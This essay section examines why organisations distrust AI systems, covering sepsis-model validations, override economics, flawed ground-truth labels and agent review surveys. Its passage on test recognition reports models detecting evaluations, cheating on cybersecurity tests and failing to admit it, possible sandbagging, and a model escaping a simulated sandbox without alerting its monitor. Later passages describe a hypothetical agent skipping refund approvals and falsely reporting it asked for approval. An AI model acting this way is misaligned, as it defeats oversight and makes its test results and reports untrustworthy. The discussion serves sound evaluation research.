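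An error's severity and timing can affect trust even when accuracy is the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators while they watched a classifier label 14 images. For most participants, the classifier made one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. All the statistically significant differences between individual conditions were in the military scenario.

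A calculating organisation would also care about severity, because a more serious error raises *L*. One participant remarked that the classifier had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". Whether the mistake came first or last, however, is weak evidence of how often the classifier will fail. The interaction between severity and timing also lost statistical significance when Freel and colleagues excluded the participants who saw no errors, so it needs replication.

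*When it really matters* (2026) found in a laboratory experiment that people became less willing to use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert when the decision was particularly important. Higher stakes are a good reason to check an algorithm more often, but not to hand the decision to someone who makes more errors.

People may judge algorithms harshly partly because algorithms are new. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) described a college admissions test in which either a human officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was, from 1 to 6. When they had read that colleges normally used human officers, the algorithm's failure scored 5.01 and the officer's identical failure 4.23. When they had read that colleges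 normally used algorithms, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank mainly because people became harsher towards the officer. The participants were judging a story and had nothing at stake, but the result suggests that a company's tolerance for a tool's errors could change as the tool becomes routine.

General resistance to AI also appears to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found that consumers responded to AI slightly more negatively on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the difference was close to zero in the most recent years. The aversion found in 2015 may therefore be weaker today, but the meta-analysis doesn't show that errors have stopped mattering, because it covers consumers' responses to AI in general rather than their reactions to errors they had seen.

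### What happens when accuracy recovers

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether distrust follows measured errors, rising when a system gets worse and falling when it improves. In their study at Paderborn University in Germany, 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did this once alone and once with advice supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had constructed the advice themselves to control how often it was wrong.

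The advised session had nine blocks of 24 images. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Participants regularly rated how much they trusted, distrusted and used the advice.

The first drop, to 75%, didn't substantially change the ratings. After the further drops, participants reported less trust and more distrust, and neither rating returned to its original level when accuracy went back up to 90%. Yet participants said they relied on the advice as much as before, and they did as well at the task as at the start.

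The published paper is inconsistent about the direction of the change. According to its abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the errors, and the signs in its regression tables seem to fit this. The results section and discussion describe trust falling and distrust rising, as does Peters in a Paderborn University press release, *AI study shows*. This second account is much more plausible. In either case, the ratings did not recover, while performance and reported use did.

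This is evidence that distrust does not always follow current performance, though the changes were small and the study measured each attitude with a single question. The lasting distrust may also have been rational, because a system that has failed badly for an hour might do so again, and 72 good images are hardly enough to rule that out. A manager whose supplier has just fixed a serious fault would probably remain wary too.

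The experiment also tested whether encouraging distrust helps. Peters and Visser had earlier argued that moderate distrust gives people a reason to stop and check. Some participants were therefore told to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. They accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% among the others, and did slightly worse overall. The warning at the start evidently didn't help them tell which advice was wrong.

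### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals are a test case for how organisations respond when errors are large, measured and public. Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

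In 2021, researchers published an external validation (a test by people other than the developer) of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, using about 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The area under the curve is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50%.

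The other figures from the validation are easy to confuse, because each counts something different.

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays in which the model raised an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases that the model flagged | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 843 of 6,971 (12%) |
| Sepsis cases that the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly | 183 of 2,552 (7%) |

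An alert that is right 12% of the time might still deserve a response. By the same reasoning as the rule for invoices, a nurse should check the patient if missing a case of sepsis is more than about eight times as bad as losing the time a check takes, and it surely is. But most of the patients the model correctly flagged were already receiving timely antibiotics. Only 183 of the 6,971 alerted patients, or one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly. A nurse who answers dozens of alerts to find one such patient has less time for other patients.

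Clinicians also learned little from the absence of an alert. About 6.6% of all patients developed sepsis, compared with 5.4% of those the model did not flag, so no hospital could sensibly stop watching a patient because the model had not raised an alert.

Epic's figures differed from the Michigan researchers' partly because Epic had built the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment. The researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. They also used a different definition of sepsis, and experts disagree about how to define it.

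Many hospitals kept using the model, although its measured errors might have led them to withdraw it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems that had used the original model for live alerts before moving to a second version, released in 2022. One of them, the University of Michigan's own, introduced the new version around November 2024, more than three years after the original model's validation. Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

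These figures don't show why hospitals kept the model, or whether their staff paid attention to it. International guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, so a hospital without a better tool may have preferred a poor one to none. Some hospitals may never have measured the model's errors. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. An error rate published by one hospital creates distrust at another only if someone there reads it and believes it applies to their hospital.

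They may have had some reason to doubt that it did. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits, the original model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best. The second version scored higher at every site, from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers then set the alert threshold at each site so that the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The second version therefore still raised about three to seven false alarms for every true one.

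The 60% figure excludes some sepsis patients. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, where the largest share was removed, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The model looks less accurate to a doctor who receives its alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used only each patient's highest relevant score, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged the scores hour by hour according to whether sepsis followed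 within eight hours.

Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version of the model, without tuning it to local patients, so other hospitals may do better. At the four health systems in the larger study, which had all tuned the model, the area under the curve for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour period. Even there, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

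Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting the model for some hours after each one, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Muting alerts to stop staff from ignoring them may therefore also block correct alerts.

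Low precision is common among such tools. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments in which between 5.8% and 54% of alerts were correct. Epic's other prediction tools have also had mixed results. In April 2026, TechTarget reported on a review of 22 external validations, covering 2.3 million patients, in which none of Epic's models had an average area under the curve above 0.79. Hospital staff who expect many false alarms from these systems are mostly right, but they have good reason to revise how many they expect, because the second sepsis model improved on the first.

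### When overrides help and when they cost money

People who distrust a system's outputs can override them, but this reduces the total number of errors only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *a* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *b* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Overrides reduce total errors only when *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, which means *p* must be greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*).

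In the Paderborn experiment, participants rejected 55% of the wrong advice and 14% of the correct advice. At those rates, rejecting advice would improve their accuracy only if the advice was wrong more than about 21% of the time. Over the whole session it was wrong 20% of the time, so the rejections made almost no difference to their overall accuracy. Participants gave the right answer in 79.3% of cases, and would have been right in 79.7% if they had accepted all the advice.

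The same reviewers would make the results of a more accurate system much worse. If a system misread 20 invoices in 1,000, they would correct 11 of them but spoil about 142 of the other 980, raising the total number of errors from 20 to about 151. Real invoice clerks would do much better, because they can compare each invoice with the order. But the example shows why a company can lose money by letting people freely override a good system, even if they catch more than half of its errors.

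In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could override a tool's stock recommendations. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

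A likely explanation is that the tool had little sales history for the growing products, so the merchants' knowledge of the market added useful information. For a part that had sold steadily for years, the records already contained most of what a merchant knew. If so, the merchants' mistake was to distrust the tool equally for both kinds of product. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit by allowing overrides only for newer products.

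Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more selective. They decided which calls about suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a tool that scored each family's risk from administrative records. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared these scores with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

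Unlike the Paderborn participants, the workers had heard the caller's account and could consult the family's records, so a low score for a family with an alarming history would look odd to them. The comparison shows that they could often recognise a miscalculated score. It does not show that their decisions were better for the children, since even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to what will happen in a family. The comparison is still a strong argument against letting the tool decide alone, because an automated system would have acted on every incorrect score until somebody noticed the fault.

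## Distrust of the measurement itself

To decide whether to check an AI system's readings of its invoices, a company needs to know how often the system misreads them. It usually has only an error rate from a test, which the vendor may have run on other companies' invoices. Measurement distrust is doubt that this rate will hold in use. It can arise without any evidence that the system makes too many errors.

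### Bad systems and bad tests

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of evidence against a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds for the belief don't support it. In a well-known example, an object looks red. If a reliable witness says it is white, that rebuts the belief that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts the belief. The lamp isn't evidence that the object is some other colour, since red objects also look red under a red lamp, but it means the observer can't tell the object's colour by looking.

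Suppose a vendor reports that its invoice system has an error rate of 1%. If the company's accountants find 40 mistakes in their first 1,000 invoices, they have rebutting evidence. If they learn instead that the vendor tested the system only on typed invoices, while a third of their own are blurry scans, they have undercutting evidence. The system may read scans well, but the 1% is no longer a good guide to how it will perform on their invoices. Testing ten times as many typed invoices would make the figure more precise but wouldn't reduce the doubt about scans.

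This doubt can change what the company should do. Suppose the accountants see a 90% chance that the error rate in use is 1%, as in the test, and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%, which is above the 1.2% at which checking starts to pay. Leaving 1,000 invoices unchecked would cost about 7,000 euros on average, compared with 6,000 for checking them. The company should therefore go back to checking, even though the score has not changed and the accountants still think the system is probably good enough to run unchecked. Checking would be worthwhile at any chance above 5% that the true rate is 5%.

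The test might also have been harder than real work, but this doesn't cancel the possibility that it was easier. The true error rate can be at most one percentage point below a measured rate of 1%, but it can be many points above it. This imbalance grows as the measured rate gets lower. If the accountants also saw a 10% chance that the system makes no errors at all, the expected rate would still be 1.3%.

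The 10% needs some basis. Anyone can say a test might be wrong, and a department that dislikes a tool can keep saying so indefinitely. The accountants have a better case because they can name a difference between the test and their own work.

### Five tools in one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes managers who gradually worked out why they doubted the good scores of AI tools. The researchers spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital while it evaluated five such tools, observing 31 meetings and conducting 22 interviews. The managers were radiologists, and most still read scans every week.

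The managers first looked at each tool's area under the curve (AUC), the measure Epic reported for its sepsis model. For these tools, the AUC is the chance that a tool ranks an image labelled as diseased above one labelled as healthy. The managers were comfortable with it because radiologists have used it for decades to judge scanners and other equipment.

Developers compare a tool's outputs with labels that they treat as correct, known as the ground truth. These labels sometimes come from biopsies, but often they are radiologists' opinions. In that case, the AUC measures how well the tool agrees with those radiologists, and a tool that copied their mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them.

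The managers checked the scores and the labellers' qualifications, then ran pilot studies on the hospital's own cases, using labels from its own staff.

| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Taken further |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Taken further |
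| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Taken further |
| Mammogram reading | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

(The score for brain tumours is a related measure of how far two outlines overlap.)

None of the five tools met expectations. The brain tumour tool included half the scalp in one outline and left out important parts of the tumour, and a manager called the result "atrocious". In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, the same researchers wrote more mildly that several of the tools did extremely poorly. The researchers describe the pilots largely through the managers' reactions, so it is hard to say how far each tool fell short.

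Once the managers had rebutting evidence, they looked for an explanation and found several reasons to doubt the published scores. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and ignored clinical information that a radiologist would consider. The developers of the bone age tool may have used different standards from the ones the hospital's radiologists had learned. In the evaluation of the mammogram tool, radiologists judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that they and the tool would have the same information. In ordinary practice, ignoring the earlier images would count as malpractice. The tool reportedly beat radiologists by 0.11, but some of that lead may have come from withholding those images.

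Finally, the managers discovered that radiologists, members of their own profession, often disagree about the same image. For bone age, a radiologist may even disagree with their own earlier reading. When the managers projected one of the hospital's brain tumour labels onto a screen, they began arguing about where its edges should be. One of them asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" and added that nobody knew.

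This undercut the hospital's pilots as well as the developers' scores. The developers had compared the mammogram tool with biopsies, while the hospital compared it mostly with one radiologist's opinion. When the two disagreed in the pilot, the tool may well have been right. One manager said the model was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others. Although the managers had started with evidence that the tools were bad, they no longer had a reliable way to judge them.

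The managers' doubts about the expert labels don't look like an excuse for rejecting the tools, because the doubts also weakened the evidence against the tools. The managers did accept the labels while the scores were good and question them only after the tools proved disappointing. Checking only unwelcome results makes people more likely to find flaws in those results than in others, but a surprising result is still a sensible reason to examine a test.

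The managers took three of the five tools further without an accuracy figure they believed. They thought the existing way to measure brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. For bone age, they hoped that working with the tool would help them improve a method that had no agreed standard. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so they could tolerate false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. The two breast tools were harder to justify because their errors could affect a cancer diagnosis and their benefits were uncertain. The ultrasound tool also took extra time, because radiologists had to draw two boxes around every lesion. The managers had similar doubts about the measurement of all five tools, and their decisions depended more on the alternatives and on the harm a mistake could do.

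The study took place in one department in 2019. The tools were image classifiers, fixed at the version their developers had submitted to regulators, and the study does not show how accurate medical AI is now. The problem with the labels has lasted longer because it comes from disagreement among experts.

### When experts disagree about the answer

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, calculated how much this disagreement limits a score. Suppose the "correct" answer to each question is whatever most experts say, and each expert independently gives that answer with probability *p*. Another expert of the same standard will score *p* on average, however good the experts are. If they typically split three to two, *p* is 0.6, and the new expert has about one chance in 60,000 of getting at least 80 of 100 questions right, compared with a 99%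 chance if *p* is 0.9.

Someone who answers by tossing a coin will get about half of the questions right on either test, which is only ten points behind the expert on the first test but forty points behind on the second. A test full of disputed questions can therefore make a poor system look almost as good as a specialist, and an excellent system look mediocre.

Elangovan and colleagues found that similar overall scores can hide a gap between radiologists and AI models. They used 500 chest X-rays from Stanford, each labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists took the same test as the AI models. The researchers compared them using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases that a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive findings that are correct. For enlarged hearts, the three radiologists scored 0.68 overall and Google's Gemini 3 model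 scored 0.66, so a hospital might conclude that they were equally good. On the images where all five labellers agreed, the three radiologists scored 0.35 higher than the model.

The ranking could even reverse when the labellers disagreed. When all five agreed about whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a pacemaker, the radiologists scored 0.98 and led both Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by more than 0.22. When the labellers split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher, at about 0.76. Both models have since been superseded, so the gaps may have changed, but the calculation applies to any system that developers judge by majority opinion.

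Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different levels of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. This would have helped the hospital's managers see whether a tool failed on clear cases or only on disputed ones. Separate results would still not show when five radiologists with the same training agree but are wrong, which only a biopsy or a later scan might reveal. The score also means least on the disputed images, which are presumably the ones where a radiologist would most like help.

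### Companies that test agents and keep the human reviewer

Companies that deploy AI agents must also decide whether passing an automated evaluation is enough to approve an agent's change to the software that customers use, or whether a person should approve it as well. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys on this by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said that they already allowed some changes based on automated checks alone, or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%.

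The August figure combines the 32% who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who were working towards allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

One possible reason is that tests have missed serious problems. In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before deployment said that within the past year at least one agent or feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. Such a failure gives a company reason to doubt its tests as well as the agent. Respondents didn't seem to be giving up on testing, however. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, and Plumb interprets the findings to mean that companies want automated evaluations, but not as the only authorisation for a change. That would fit distrust of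 the measurement, since a company that trusted its tests but thought its agents were bad could act on the low scores.

The surveys are weak evidence of a trend, though. Only 140 people answered in August, about 118 of them from organisations that used agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points, and this sample was not random. The two surveys drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part.

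Plumb notes that the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but says the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. This rules out one difference between the samples as the explanation, but not others. Companies seldom rewrite their release rules in a month, and the use of one firm's evaluation tools would be just as unlikely to almost double in that time. Both changes are easier to explain if rather different companies answered in August. The surveys support the claim that many companies keep a person in the loop after a system has passed its tests, but not the claim that a fifth of them changed their minds over the summer.

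The 61% is also easy to misread as a failure rate. If each release that passed its tests had a 1% chance of failing with customers, a company with 94 releases a year would have a 61% chance of at least one such failure. The figure is therefore compatible with fairly good tests, but it is still a reason to keep human review where one failure would be very expensive. VentureBeat did not establish that these failures caused the greater caution.

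### Systems that recognise a test

Many current AI agents can detect signs of a test, such as invented data or an obstacle that seems too convenient. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes a good score less reliable, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. An X-ray classifier, by contrast, cannot tell whether an image comes from a test or from a patient.

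In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report on overseeing AI systems. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

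Suppose a bank thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent would misuse customer records in ordinary work. The bank has a test that a safe agent passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance that it is unsafe drops from 20% to less than 3%. Now suppose that an unsafe agent would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did. It would then pass 82% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance that the agent is unsafe only to about 18%. The bank would still have no evidence of misbehaviour, but the pass would be only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

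The example assumes that recognition always changes behaviour, and the 96% figure doesn't establish that. A model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and carry on as usual. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's audit connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema argues that Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer knows that the test results need correcting but not how to correct them.

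According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, which could weaken behavioural tests as evidence. The company also considered whether a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares results from a test of whether models respected warnings with similar cases from real use of its programming tool, Codex. The models behaved worse in the test, though most people would expect a model to behave better when it recognises one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and in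 5% to 24% of real ones.

The likely explanation is that the models often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 23% of attempts where they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their working material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases matched real cases only approximately, and the study covered only six models. Still, the result suggests that evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better.

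Models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use. A company choosing between two agents could therefore have used the scores to pick the better one, even though the scores were a poor estimate of how often either agent would ignore a warning. Whether to doubt a test depends partly on what the company wants to decide with it. The ranking may be enough to choose a supplier, but a company deciding whether to check an agent's work needs to know how often that agent ignores warnings.

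Other flaws bias scores in a known direction. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five sometimes cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and others probed the software that ran the test. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a score that counts these runs as successes overstates their skill. Asking the models didn't help much, since they acknowledged their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

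A company that distrusts its tests can instead monitor the agent during real work, but then it has to trust the monitor. In an AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. 凤凰网 reports that when it did make an attempt in the weakest environment, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in roughly one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a lack of alarms is better evidence against elaborate misconduct than simple misconduct.

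## Distrust after a breach of values or rules

An AI system can do its task well and still lose an organisation's trust by breaking one of the organisation's rules or values. Suppose a shop lets its AI agent issue refunds but requires a manager's approval for any refund above 200 euros. The agent refunds a customer 500 euros without asking. The shop did owe the customer the money, so the agent's task score goes up, but the manager is alarmed and cuts off the agent's access to payments.

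### From a breach to distrust

The manager gets from the refund to distrust in four steps:

1. The shop holds a norm, which is that large refunds need approval.
2. The agent's output breaks the norm.
3. The manager attributes the breach to the agent's design or disposition (a lasting tendency to act in a certain way) and not to a passing accident.
4. The manager infers that the agent will do the same, or something like it, in future.

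The process can stop at any of these steps. Many norms are unwritten, and an airline may realise it objects to charging stranded rail passengers more only after its pricing system has done so. People also hold different norms. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, give the example of security robots that patrol car parks to prevent break-ins. A driver who cares mostly about safety may not object to them, while one who cares about privacy may distrust them. Making the robots better at spotting suspicious behaviour would hardly reassure the second driver.

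Somebody also has to notice the breach. A system that skips approvals but issues correct refunds can continue for much longer than one that fails to issue refunds, because customers don't complain when they get the right refund.

The third step depends on what the manager finds in the logs. The manager will blame the setting if a colleague accidentally set the limit to 2,000 euros, but will blame the agent if it had the correct limit and went ahead because the manager was slow to reply. The cause also affects how far the distrust spreads. Sitkin and Roth thought that doubts about values spread from one task to all tasks. Here they probably should spread to some other tasks, because an agent that skips one approval to save time might skip others, such as those for discounts or changes to customer accounts, but the manager has no new reason to doubt the agent's answers about opening hours.

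### Why one breach can outweigh one error

In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed a theory that may explain why people react so strongly to a single breach. They argued that people draw different conclusions from failures of morality and failures of skill. Most people assume that an honest person won't steal even when it would be easy, while a dishonest person behaves honestly much of the time, since theft is often impossible or risky. They therefore treat one theft as strong evidence of dishonesty, but one honest act as weak evidence of honesty. With skill, a single success is much stronger evidence than a single failure, because a good pianist can have a bad night, but a bad pianist can't play a difficult sonata by luck.

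Invented figures can illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose one bookkeeper in ten is dishonest, and a dishonest bookkeeper falsifies an entry in 5% of months and an honest one in 0.01%. After a month with a falsified entry, the chance that the bookkeeper is dishonest rises from 10% to 98%. Suppose also that one in ten is incompetent, and an incompetent bookkeeper makes an arithmetic mistake in 60% of months and a competent one in 20%. After a month with a mistake, the chance that the bookkeeper is incompetent rises only from 10% to 25%.

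The 98% depends on the assumption that honest people almost never falsify anything. A similar assumption is less plausible for AI agents, because their outputs vary by chance. Suppose a well-designed agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks and a badly designed one once in 100, and that one agent in ten is badly designed. If an agent breaks a rule in its first task, there is a 92% chance that it is badly designed. But if it has done 1,000 tasks and broken a rule in just one, the chance is well below 1%, because a badly designed agent would have broken about ten. A shop needs full logs to make this calculation, and will probably overreact if it hears only about the one breach.

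The calculation assumes that breaches occur at random. But if the agent skips approval whenever a manager takes more than an hour to reply, it and every copy of it will do so every time. Anyone who works out the cause can then learn a lot from one breach. The same is true of ordinary errors. A system that misreads one invoice because of the supplier's unusual layout will misread all of that supplier's invoices. For software, whether a failure is systematic therefore matters more than whether it breaks a rule or shows a lack of skill.

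Deception is an exception because it can hide other breaches. If an agent falsely reports that it asked for approval, the logs of its other 999 tasks are less reassuring, at least where they depend on its own reports. An organisation has good reason to treat a false report much as it would an employee's lie, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

### Advice that contradicts company policy

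In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) tested how 349 employees react to such breaches, using a hiring scenario in which an AI system's recommendation could contradict the company's stated hiring policy. Ghasemaghaei looked for a reaction called psychological contract breach. A psychological contract is an employee's unwritten understanding of what they and their employer owe each other, and people feel a breach when the employer seems to have broken its side.

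When the AI's recommendation contradicted the policy, employees felt this breach more strongly. This feeling reduced their trust in the AI's integrity, meaning its adherence to principles they accept, and they relied less on its recommendation.

These employees held the AI to a promise their employer had made. The same recommendation might have caused no trouble at a company with a different policy. In a further analysis, Ghasemaghaei compared a policy that put performance first with one that emphasised diversity and inclusion, and found a stronger backlash when the company had expressed its policy in terms of values. If this result holds up, a company that advertises its values risks a stronger backlash when its software contradicts them. But Ghasemaghaei carried out this analysis after seeing the main results, so the finding needs to be tested in a new study.

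When employees found the AI less opaque, their trust in its integrity was more likely to lead them to rely on it, but they also reacted more negatively to a breach. Perhaps people who think they understand a system find it harder to dismiss a breach as a glitch.

Employees who rejected advice that contradicted company policy may simply have been following the policy, which could explain the drop in reliance without any distrust of the AI. The link between reliance and trust in the AI's integrity suggests that distrust played some part. Researchers could find out how large a part by checking whether the same employees also reject the AI's next recommendation when it complies with the policy. The order of the feelings is also partly an assumption, since someone could lose trust in the AI first and then blame the employer for choosing it.

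### Harm by error and harm by choice

Kox and colleagues tested the attribution step directly by giving people two different explanations for the same harm. In their study, 44 students, nearly all Dutch, each carried out two simulated military missions on a computer. A virtual guide led them through an area with hidden explosives, which it was supposed to detect. The guide was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, though a researcher in the next room controlled both.

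In each mission, the guide first avoided an explosive. Later, another exploded a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no damage. In one mission, the guide then said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity three times, on a scale from 1 to 5.

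| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before hearing any explanation, the students mainly doubted the guide's ability. When they learned that it had made an error, their ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. Learning that it had made a choice lowered their benevolence rating further and barely changed their integrity rating. The explosion was equally harmless in both missions, so the difference came from the guide's explanation.

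However, the guide that made an error also said "I failed to advise you correctly", which is close to an apology, while the guide that made a choice admitted no fault. The admission may explain some of the recovery. The choice also did not clearly break a rule, because the researchers had told the students to inspect the area quickly as well as thoroughly. Kox and colleagues designed the choice as a trade-off because they think real machines are more likely to harm people through trade-offs than through selfishness.

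The students' willingness to take the same guide on another mission averaged 2.5 after a choice and 3.0 after an error, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is decent evidence that a choice does more lasting damage to people's view of a guide than an error does, but it does not establish that people become less willing to use one.

Kox and colleagues found no sign that a robot guide lost less trust than a human guide after knowingly exposing someone to danger, but with only 22 students for each type of guide, they could easily have missed a modest difference. They had expected people to judge the two differently, citing earlier research by Hidalgo and others, who concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. On that view, the robot should lose less trust because people would give less weight to the fact that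 it acted knowingly.

Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, did find a difference. They asked 121 people in Germany, mostly psychology students, to imagine they were responsible for hiring trainees at an insurance company. In each of 12 rounds, participants received a shortlist of applicants, supposedly from either a colleague or an automated system. They rated the colleague or system, then accepted or rejected the list. The company's goals included diversity, but in rounds five to eight the shortlists consisted mainly of men. Before round nine, participants received an apology for the imbalance and were told that the problem had been solved.

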